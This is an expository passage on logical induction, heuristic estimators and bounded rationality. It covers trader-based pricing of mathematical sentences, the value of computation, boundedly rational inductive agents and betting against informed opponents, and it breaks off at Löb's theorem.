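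The bookies are called traders. A trader is a program that takes the number n and produces a trading strategy for day n, in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including day n into orders to buy and sell. For example, one strategy compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, where that number equals the price gap in pounds. If the prices are 40p and 50p, it buys a tenth of a share for 4p and sells a tenth of a share for 5p. The two holdings cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader gains a penny without any information about what φ means.

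### Which gains count

PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, so shares in them never pay out. To value a trader's holdings anyway, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". The worlds still possible on day n are those in which every sentence in D_n is true.

Many of these worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, there is an open world where the 87,653rd digit of π is both 7 and 8 until the list contains theorems that rule it out. Halpern and Pucella used similar impossible worlds to describe Alice, and here the test that removes them is explicit. A program can check any finite set of sentences against the list using only the simplest part of logic, and the test removes more worlds as the list grows.

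A trader's holdings, including the money it has spent or received, have a definite value in each open world. Let T_i be the trader's trades on day i, and W(T_1 + ... + T_n) the value in world W of all its trades through day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world open on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited.

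Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20p and ten in ψ at 30p, for £5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every open world, so the shares are always worth at least £10 together. The trader is at least £5 ahead, even though PA will never prove either sentence. If the trader could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

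A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a list of theorems, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently computable" refers to the limit on the trader's running time. The criterion is weaker than demanding that nobody can ever make a Dutch book against the reasoner. A trader may win a million pounds from a logical inductor, as long as its possible winnings are limited or its possible losses are unlimited.

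### A theorem stuck at 85p

Nearly all the results about logical inductors are proved by assuming that the prices have some fault, describing a trader that profits from it, and concluding that a logical inductor can't have that fault. For example, suppose a theorem φ first appears on the list on day 1,000 and its price stays at 85p for ever.

1. Consider a trader that does nothing before day 1,000 and buys one share in φ every day from then on. This program is very fast, since the number 1,000 is part of its text.
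2. From day 1,000, φ is true in every open world. Each share cost 85p and is worth £1, which is a gain of 15p.
3. After k purchases, the trader is £0.15 × k ahead in every open world. That is £150 after a thousand purchases and £150,000 after a million.
4. The trader has never been behind, and its gains exceed any limit. So it exploits the market, and the market is not a logical inductor.

The criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including one with the right sentence and the right day written into its program, so nobody has to know in advance which theorem has the wrong price or when its proof will arrive. The same argument works for any price that settles below £1, so the price of every theorem must approach £1. A similar trader that sells instead of buying shows that the price of every refutable sentence must approach £0.

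The price of every sentence φ must also settle to a limit, P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ). If the price of φ fell below 40p and rose above 60p infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20p each time. To count as exploiting the market, the trader must not keep increasing its stake. If it bought and sold ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, it would profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit.

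The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose PA proves that φ and ψ can't both be true, and the prices settle at 30p for φ, 40p for ψ and 60p for "φ or ψ". A trader can sell one share of φ and one of ψ for a total of 70p, and buy one share of "φ or ψ" for 60p. Once the list excludes worlds where φ and ψ are both true, the payouts on these shares cancel in every open world. The trader keeps 10p and can do the same the next day. So P_∞(φ or ψ) must equal P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). By Gaifman's work, this condition and the results for theorems and refutable sentences make the limiting prices coherent probabilities.

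Demski's earlier method was coherent in the limit too. Logical inductors improve on it by having reasonable prices earlier.

### How to find prices that no trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since there are infinitely many traders and their orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm with three parts.

The first part limits what each trader can lose. It needs a list that includes every efficient trader, but no program can tell in general which programs are efficient. So the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on. A copy scales down any trade that could take its losses beyond its budget in an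 open world. Any trader that can exploit the market has a limit on its possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades.

The second part adds all the copies together into one combined trader. The copy of trader number k with a budget of £b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the combined trader can lose is therefore the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is £2. If one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could as well. It would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, and the other copies could lose at most £2 between them. (The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still compute it. Only the first n traders take part on day n, and all copies of a trader with sufficiently large budgets make the same trades.)

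The third part sets the prices for each day n so that the combined trader's orders for that day gain at most 2^(−n) pounds in any world. The combined trader then gains less than £1 over all days together, so it does not exploit the market. It follows that no efficient trader exploits the market.

A market with one sentence shows why the third part can succeed. A trial price is adjusted by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracting the number it would sell, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The goal is to find a price that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At such a price, the trader doesn't trade, buys at £1, or sells at £0, so it can't make a profit. If the trader buys 0.6 − p shares at a price of £p, and sells when this number is negative, the unchanged price is £0.60. If it buys one share whatever the price, the unchanged price is £1.

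For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged, provided that the orders vary continuously with the prices. Without continuity, a trader could buy one share at any price below 50p and sell one at 50p or above. It would gain from buying if the sentence is true and from selling if the sentence is false, so every price would leave it a possible gain. The criterion therefore covers only traders with continuous strategies, for which a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. As the price rises, such a trader can't switch from buying to selling without passing a price at which it does neither.

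Brouwer's theorem does not provide the prices, and they may not be fractions that a program can write down exactly. The algorithm tries sets of fractions until it finds one that is close enough, which is why it allows a gain of 2^(−n) rather than 0.

### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be theorems, and suppose a program can write down φ_n in fewer steps than some fixed power of n. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows. The program only has to write the statements, and their proofs can be arbitrarily long.

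Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general. For each particular n, it can still prove "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", because a record of the run is a proof. If the first of these statements is proved after 1 day, the second after 10 days, the third after 100, and so on, the twentieth is proved after 10^19 days. Yet after some point in the sequence, a logical inductor gives the n-th statement a probability close to 1 by day n.

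The argument for this result uses a trader that buys a share in φ_n when its price on day n is below, say, 90p, then waits for φ_n to be proved before buying again. The trader never has more than £1 at risk and gains at least 10p each time. If the price were below 90p for infinitely many n, the trader's gains would grow without limit. The waits may be enormous, but the criterion doesn't restrict their length.

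Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that writes the statements to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and the logical inductor to his colleague G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy checked them rigorously. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

A logical inductor also learns relations between statements it can't yet settle. In the example of the slow program, the probabilities of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about 1 for each n, before the reasoner can tell which is true. If exactly three statements in every group of seven are true, the seven probabilities come to add up to about 3. This works for any such linear relation if a program can write down the cases efficiently. These theorems give an agent some guidance before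 it has proved a connection, which Hacking's rule did not, but only for connections that belong to a repeated pattern.

"Ahead of proof" means ahead of the list. Calculating the prices for day n can take far longer than writing down the statements, and an ordinary program might finish some of the proofs in that time. The reasoner saves computing time only when a proof takes longer than the price calculation. Every version of the algorithm has such cases, because the theorem allows proof lengths to grow faster than the algorithm's running time.

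### Digits that look random

Some sequences have no pattern of truths to learn. One example is the sequence of statements "the digit of π at position A(n) is a 7", where A(n) is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4) is far beyond anything a computer could count to. Each statement is true or false, but nobody has an efficient way to tell which, so a sensible reasoner would give each a probability of about 10%.

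Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for a sequence of statements to look random to a logical inductor. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient rule that picks infinitely many statements from it, the share of truths among those picked approaches p. These rules include ones that depend continuously on the market's prices. For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n), the probability the inductor assigns to the nth statement on day n, approaches p.

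To see why, suppose that the frequency is 10% but the price is below 8p infinitely often. A trader that buys shares on those occasions pays less than 8p for each, and by the definition, about one in ten will turn out to be worth £1, so they are worth 10p on average. If the trader limits how many unsettled shares it holds at once, its profit can grow without bound.

Nobody has proved that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, or even that a tenth of them are 7s. So the theorem gives the expected 10% only if these digits are as hard to predict as they seem. Once the reasoner learns a particular digit, the price of the statement that it is a 7 moves to £0 or £1.

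Among the statements a logical inductor prices at 80p, the proportion that are true settles at 80% if it settles at all. If it doesn't settle, it still comes back close to 80% infinitely often. Even a good reasoner's record can keep swinging in this way. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one unpredictable digit is even. A good reasoner prices each statement at 50p as long as it can't work out the digit for that block. But in the middle of a block of a billion truths, nearly everything it has priced at 50p so far is true. The next block may be entirely false, and the proportion then swings the other way. Someone who inspects the record on one particular day may therefore get a misleading impression of how good the reasoner is.

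### Statements that have no proof either way

A logical inductor never becomes permanently certain of a statement that PA neither proves nor refutes. Its limiting probability P_∞(φ) is less than 1 if PA doesn't prove φ, and greater than 0 if PA doesn't refute φ.

Suppose PA doesn't refute φ but the price falls towards 0. A trader with £1 buys one share when the price is below 50p, another when it is below 25p, another below 12.5p, and so on. It spends less than £1 in total, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since PA never refutes φ, there is always an open world where φ is true, and the trader's gains in those worlds also grow without limit. So the price can't approach 0.

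If PA doesn't refute φ, P_∞(φ) also has a lower bound of C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where C is a fixed positive number and κ(φ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints φ. So unless C is extremely small, short sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes can't end up with extremely small probabilities.

"PA is consistent" is a sentence of this kind, so a logical inductor over PA never converges to certainty about it. But the inductor does become confident about limited versions. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1. Similarly, if a program never halts but PA cannot prove this, the inductor always leaves some chance that the program will halt. But the probability it assigns on day n to the program halting within f(n) steps approaches 0. Someone deciding whether to wait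 another hour for a program to finish needs only the limited statement.

### A sentence about its own price

Gödel's method lets us write a sentence χ_n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50p. If the price is below 50p, the sentence is true and a share is worth £1; otherwise, it is false and a share is worth nothing. Every price is therefore either too low or too high.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) approaches 0.5. If the sentence uses another threshold strictly between 0 and 1, its price approaches that threshold instead. Traders could profit by buying if the price were well below 0.5, or by selling if it were well above. Their strategies are continuous, so their orders can't change abruptly as the price crosses 0.5.

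They illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. If you are nearly certain of the claim then, you make it false, and if you doubt it, you make it true. Your confidence is stable only when it is so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that mark.

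The example also shows that no logical inductor can compute its exact prices in polynomial time, as its traders compute their orders. If a program could do so, a trader could run it to find out whether χ_n was priced below 50p, then buy a fixed number of shares if it was and sell them if it wasn't. The order would be continuous, because it wouldn't take the market price as an input. The trader would gain at least 50p on each sentence, so the market would fail the criterion.

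Logical inductors also develop accurate beliefs about their own current prices and mostly trust their future ones. This matters for whether a computer can trust its own later reasoning.

### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that researchers have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten more followed. The fact that one short criterion has so many consequences is good evidence that it captures something important. But many of those consequences describe only the algorithm's behavior in the limit, or are approximations that may take a very long time to become good.

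The logical induction criterion allows any behaviour on a finite number of days. If someone takes a logical inductor and sets every price to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true if they set every price to 0 for the first 10^100 days. So knowing that a program satisfies the criterion gives no reason to trust its prices on any given day.

No program can calculate, for every sentence, how long to wait before trusting its price. Suppose a program could take a sentence φ and a margin ε and output a day after which φ's price stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side.

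1. The first search looks for a proof of φ.
2. The second looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one named for that margin, on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.
3. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't.
4. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds and the first can't.

A computable bound on how long convergence takes for every sentence would give a decision procedure for provability, which Church and Turing showed is impossible. Useful bounds may still exist for special kinds of sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how to trade running time against speed of convergence.

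Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time for their algorithm, because it depends on arbitrary choices such as the order in which it lists the traders. They present the algorithm as a theoretical model and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives simpler ones more weight. No program can carry this out, but practical methods also combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to practical methods too. Their traders add something to the usual approach, because a trader can correct a contradiction in the prices without predicting whether any sentence is true. The theorems don't show whether this will lead to a usable program.

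In their shorter account, Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The algorithm arrives at a price of 70p by searching for prices that leave the combined trader without a profit, and this search doesn't produce a reason that a person could check.

Users also can't direct the algorithm to work only on a chosen question, such as whether a particular number is prime, even if they need the answer by noon. How an agent should choose what to think about is part of the problem of deciding under limited time.

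Finally, the criterion provides no guarantee about questions such as "what if this theorem were false?" Mathematicians can often answer them sensibly. They might say, for example, that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. A logical inductor's probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. If ψ is consistent with PA, these conditional probabilities behave like the prices of a logical inductor that has ψ as an extra axiom. But if PA refutes ψ, the list eventually rules out every world in which ψ is true. No world is then left in which to value a trader's later gains, so the criterion no longer constrains the answers. Such questions matter for agents that reason about actions they will not take.

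### Scoring methods and weighing arguments

MacFie's approach, which scores methods by their average penalty on a class of questions, avoids some of these difficulties because it has a weaker goal. For example, it can compare two methods that each have a minute per question. But someone has to choose the class, and a single question, such as whether Aaronson's 432,150 is composite, can belong to several classes with different best answers. A logical inductor doesn't require this choice, because its traders test the prices against every efficient way of grouping the statements. The tradeoff is that its guarantees may take effect too late to be useful.

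Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, start from the arguments that mathematicians use to make estimates. One such argument estimates the chance that a large number N and N + 2 are both prime. The usual estimate for each is 1 in ln N, so if the two are independent, the chance for both is 1 in (ln N)², or about 1 in 5.3 million for numbers of a thousand digits. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, so they are both odd half the time, whereas independence would imply a quarter. This doubles the estimate. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 multiplies it by three quarters. Including every other prime in the same way gives a final estimate about 1.32 times the original.

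None of these steps is a proof, and each revises the previous answer. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu gave the starting assumption the name in the title. They proposed looking for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a list of arguments. Such an algorithm could work on one chosen question, and a person could see which arguments had changed the estimate. However, no candidate they knew of had all the properties they wanted, and it was unclear whether any algorithm could use good arguments without being misled by bad ones selected to push the estimate in one direction. Demski's reasoner could be misled in a similar way by someone who chose which true implications to reveal to it.

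Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns part of this programme into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. Such a circuit has 2^(2n) possible inputs that end in n zeros. If it scrambled its inputs at random, about one in 2^n of these, or about 2^n in all, would give an output that also ended in n zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an astonishing coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. The paper conjectures that an efficient program can check such explanations. Every circuit with no such inputs would have a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts, and for at least 99% of random circuits, the program would accept none. An accepted explanation would not be a proof, because the program may also accept explanations for a few circuits that do have such inputs.

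## How should an agent decide before it has finished reasoning?

An agent that gives an unproved statement a probability can bet on it at once or think more first. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Savage called in 1967 for a way to account for the resources that thinking uses, and Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed the basic method the following year. Good wanted to control how chess programs search. He later called the resulting standard "type II rationality" and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

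### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent assigns a statement a probability of 0.6 and can bet £10 on it at even odds. It gains £10 if the statement is true and loses £10 if it is false.

- If the agent bets now, its expected gain is 0.6 × £10 − 0.4 × £10 = £2.
- If it first settles the statement at a cost of c, it bets only if the statement turns out to be true. Its expected gain is 0.6 × £10 − c, or £6 − c.

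So thinking is worthwhile as long as its cost, c, is below £4. The computation is worth £4 only because there is a 40% chance that its result will change what the agent does and save it from a £10 loss. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.99, the same computation would be worth only 10p.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a general theory around 1990. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

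The theory applies to single steps of reasoning as well as to whole calculations. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, quotes Turing's remark that the rules of logic permit very many next steps, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound and a fallacious one. Icard therefore assesses an inference by how much it helps the agent do what it is trying to do. A waiter who has learned where two of three dishes go infers who ordered the third because he has to serve it. Countless other conclusions follow from the same facts, but he has no use for them.

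Most computations only shift a probability. Suppose that settling the statement in the example takes two computations at £1 each. The first moves the agent's probability to 0.7 or 0.5, with equal chances, and the second settles it. After the first alone, the bet is worth £4 or nothing, an average of £2, which is no better than betting at once, and the agent has spent £1. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore not start. But doing both computations gives an average of £6 − £2 = £4, twice what the agent gets by betting now. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following this one-step rule would keep computing, an agent following the best policy would too, so the only mistake the first agent can make about when to stop is stopping too early.

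They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the gain from knowing everything relevant, divided by the cost of one computation. In the example that gain is £4 and each step costs 10p, so the agent should take at most 40 steps on average. A particular run may take many more, so a perfectly rational agent sometimes spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. If the evidence keeps cancelling out, the agent can end up back where it started, with the same reason to continue as before, regardless of what it has already spent.

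Which computation is worth doing also depends on the agent's other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, put here in pounds, option A is equally likely to gain or lose £1.50, option B is equally likely to pay £0.25 or £1.75, and finding out the value of either costs 20p. With only these two options, the agent should examine A first. If a third option pays exactly £1, the agent should examine B first. No method that scores each possible computation separately can get both cases right.

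These ideas have worked in game-playing programs. Russell and Wefald had encouraging results in Othello, and Hay and colleagues improved on a widely used method for choosing which moves to simulate in Go. That method came from the theory of slot machines, where trying a bad machine costs money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the method too rarely simulated moves that seemed poor. It also had no rule for when to stop simulating.

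### The regress

In the example, the agent knew what the computation would cost and that it would settle the question. Someone looking for a proof usually knows neither, and no program can calculate, for every search, how long it must run. The agent can estimate both, but estimating also takes computing time. If a careful estimate costs 50p, the agent should ask whether it is worth 50p, and answering that takes more computing time. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem.

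The theory also needs probabilities for the results of computations that the agent hasn't performed. Hay and colleagues assume that these results have a known joint probability distribution, but limited reasoners can't guarantee the coherence this requires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises this objection to several attempts to define bounded rationality. A logical inductor, a market whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, supplies probabilities without assuming coherence at the start. But *ARCHES* also points out that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need.

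In practice, designers end the regress with a rule that takes little computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) accepts that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but argues that some reasoning about what to compute can still be better than none. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it.

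Russell and Subramanian propose a more principled solution, which they call bounded optimality. They ask which program would do best overall on a given machine in a given environment, rather than which deliberation would be best in each case. The best program might bet at once whenever the stake is below £1 and compute for one second otherwise. It will get some bets wrong, but no other program for that machine does better overall. It applies its rule without having to justify it, so there is no regress while it runs. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as an example.

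This seems the right standard for judging a program, but a designer with limited time still has to find the program. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, add that finding one is hard in general, and that they can build agents that meet their own criterion only because it requires reasonable behaviour in the long run.

### Accurate beliefs and bad choices

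Oesterheld and colleagues report Garrabrant's finding that an agent built for the long run can't simply use a logical inductor to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. This approach fails because the agent needs beliefs about actions it won't take.

Suppose the agent can take either a £5 note or a £10 note every day. It compares the payoffs it expects from taking each note. A bet about what happens if the agent takes the £10 is conditional, so the market refunds it whenever the agent takes the £5. Suppose also that one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the £10. The agent believes the market and takes the £5. The trader gets a refund and makes the same bet the next day.

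This can go on for ever without violating the logical induction criterion. The agent correctly expects £5 from taking the £5, and it never finds out that its estimate for the £10 is absurd. (An agent that searches for proofs about its own choice can go wrong in a similar way, which a later section explains.)

The usual remedy is exploration, which means trying every action now and then. If the agent takes the note it thinks worse on 1% of days, and the market can't predict which days, the trader's bet sometimes takes effect and loses money. The agent then learns to take the £10 on nearly all the remaining days. Exploration costs it £5 on one day in a hundred, an average of 5p a day. But if the action it thought worse destroyed equipment worth £1 million, the same policy would average £10,000 a day in losses.

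Exploration can also give misleading evidence. Suppose the agent receives a daily bonus of £100 multiplied by the probability that its inductor assigned to its taking the £5. An agent that always took the £5 would eventually receive about £105 a day, and one that always took the £10 would receive about £10. But the inductor can't predict which days the agent will explore, so on those days the bonus is the same whichever note the agent takes. The agent's records therefore show that taking the £10 earns £5 more, so it learns to take the £10, and the bonus almost disappears. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational in problems of this kind, but the agent clearly can't tell from the records of occasional experiments how much it would earn by adopting a different policy.

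An agent can't safely try some decisions even once. For example, it can't publish a secret key on 1% of days to see what happens, because the key stops being secret the first time. The agent's beliefs would eventually become accurate, but that doesn't help, because the logical induction criterion allows any prices on a finite number of days, including the day of the decision.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

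Oesterheld and colleagues' theory doesn't use beliefs about untaken actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent didn't choose.

The agent learns from a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and gives a number, called a promise, for the reward that option will bring. One hypothesis might be "take the £10 note and get £10". The list might contain every program that runs within a set time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

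1. It doesn't overestimate. Over the first T rounds, the average of its estimates minus its rewards must have a limit of at most 0 as T grows.
2. It has grounds for every rejection. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it again and again by following its recommendation. Over these tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

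A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, or its balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins with a full bid, so its balance soon becomes too small to win. One that promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6 breaks even and can keep bidding indefinitely.

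Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. In an example from the paper, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over time, these payments add up to an unlimited amount for each hypothesis, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again if the agent keeps rejecting it. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, and this total limits how far the agent can overestimate.

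With the two notes, the agent always gets the promised reward when it follows the hypothesis that recommends the £10, so it can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. A refund can't protect a false claim about the £10, because the agent has to take the note to test the hypothesis.

The promises matter because an agent that repeated whatever had been followed by high rewards could favor a worse policy. Suppose each option is a number that the agent receives as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and the largest number otherwise. If the agent happens to test the first policy mostly in rounds where every number is below 0.5, the second policy can have the better average even though it is worse. A hypothesis that promises the largest number and delivers it keeps its promise in every round, so its record doesn't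 depend on which rounds the agent uses to test it.

### What the agent is sure to learn

If every round includes an option guaranteed to give at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the guaranteed amount, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of those amounts. Similarly, when options have rewards that look random to any program with the agent's resources, the agent does at least as well as the average of those rewards.

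An example with distant binary digits of π shows how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward x, which varies from round to round, and a reward equal to one of these digits (0 or 1). We assume that nobody with the agent's resources can predict the digits better than chance.

1. A hypothesis that recommends x and promises x always keeps its promise. So from some round onwards, the agent's estimate is at least x.
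2. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 gets 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must also come to be at least 0.49. The same is true for 0.499 and every other number below 0.5.
3. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the fixed reward when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

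An agent that meets the criterion can also handle a problem that would lead a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. If an omniscient agent knew it would choose the first option, it would see that the second gave 1 and choose that instead, contradicting what it knew. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that choosing the second option always gives 0, and settles on the first.

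Two such agents playing against each other can learn to cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the theorem allows almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure alone, so it doesn't predict which pattern they will learn.

### What it leaves open

The guarantees may take a very long time to have any effect. Suppose hypothesis number 1 promises 0.5 and earns it in every round, while number 10 can earn 0.6. Number 10 can't win an auction until its allowance adds up to more than 0.5. With the allowance described above, this takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds, or some 90,000 years at a billion rounds a second. The criterion also permits an allowance that shrinks like one over the square root of n, which would cut the wait to fewer than 700 rounds but give more money to hypotheses that make false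 promises.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They argue that no theory could answer such questions. They also leave open whether the criterion can be modified to give the agent coherent beliefs like those of a logical inductor.

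The agent also considers only the reward in the present round, even though its choices may affect which problems it faces later. An option that yields 0.9 now but leaves only worthless options afterwards therefore counts as better under this criterion than one that yields 0.8 and does no harm. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that continues to predict a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, so it may have to try a disastrous action to find out that the prediction was wrong. The theory is therefore a good account of how to learn from repeated decisions but a poor guide to irreversible ones.

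*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that plan ahead and predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. If the true description of the world, including the agent, is among the possibilities an agent considers, its predictions become accurate and its behaviour approaches a best response to its own beliefs. This may not be a best response to the facts, because an agent can accurately predict everything that happens and still hold a false belief about an action it never takes.

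### Bets chosen by someone who knows the answer

All these results depend on where the decision problems come from. Suppose an agent gives each distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7, and will buy or sell for 10p a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7. It should roughly break even if the digits are picked by someone who doesn't know them.

Now suppose that a bettor has already computed ten of the digits, exactly one of which is a 7. The bettor sells the agent tickets on the other nine, which are worthless, and the agent loses 90p. The bettor also buys a ticket on the 7 from the agent for 10p, and the agent loses another 90p when that ticket pays out. The agent has lost £1.80 in total, even though its 10% estimate was accurate across all ten digits, because the estimate was too high for the nine digits the bettor chose to sell tickets on and too low for the one the bettor chose to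 buy.

This is why MacFie describes scoring by averages as betting "against nature", meaning that the questions aren't chosen to cause losses. MacFie also cites a result showing that a clever opponent may not need much more computing power than the agent. Suppose a polynomial-time program sets prices for statements that a given logical formula can be made true. Unless P = NP, some polynomial-time buyer can gain more than a fixed amount at infinitely many formula sizes. The result builds on work showing that if a problem of this kind is hard at all, it is easy to find cases that defeat a given efficient method.

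A logical inductor resists every polynomial-time trader, but only because it spends longer calculating its prices than the traders spend placing their orders. It has no such protection against a bettor with more computing time. The theorem about digits that look random doesn't help, because it covers only selections that an efficient rule could make, and this bettor chooses its bets by knowing the answers.

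One partial defence is for the agent to be able to refuse the ticket. If it can keep its 10p in every round, the result about guaranteed rewards applies, and a boundedly rational inductive agent's average loss from buying worthless tickets shrinks towards zero, however much the seller knows. Oesterheld and colleagues present this as protection against schemes for extracting money. But it limits only the long-run average loss. The seller may win many times before the agent learns to refuse, and a single large bet could come before the agent has learned anything.

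An agent with some idea of who is making the offers can do better by treating each offer as evidence. Suppose half of the people selling tickets know the digit and sell only worthless ones, and the other half pick digits at random. The chance that a ticket on offer will pay out is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10%, or 5%, so the agent should pay no more than 5p. If half of the people *buying* tickets know the digit and buy only winning ones, the chance that a ticket they ask for will pay out is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%, or 55%, so the agent should charge at least 55p. It can still trade, but with a wide gap between its two prices. This defence depends on knowing roughly how many bettors are informed, and informed bettors have good reason to hide that they are.

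The agent can also prevent the bettor from choosing which side of the bet to take. If the agent names a price of 10p and a fair coin toss then determines whether it buys or sells, its expected loss is zero on every digit, because whatever it would lose on one side it would gain on the other. But an informed bettor has no reason to accept these terms, and the agent often can't impose them. The agent could instead compute the digit itself. This is more worthwhile when the offer comes from someone who may know the answer, but if the digit took the bettor a month to compute, an agent that has to reply within a minute can only refuse.

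## Can a computer trust its own future proofs?

An agent that is short of time can leave a decision to a later version of itself, or to a successor with faster hardware or a better search method. It must now decide whether to rely on conclusions the successor hasn't reached yet. A natural rule is to accept whatever the successor proves, since a sound system proves nothing false. But an agent that acts only on proofs also needs a proof that this rule is safe, and a system like Peano arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true.

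### Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the best-known limit of this kind. A consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if a program can recognise its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs, as PA does. For PA, consistency is the arithmetical sentence "not □(0 = 1)", which is true exactly when PA has no proof that 0 = 1.

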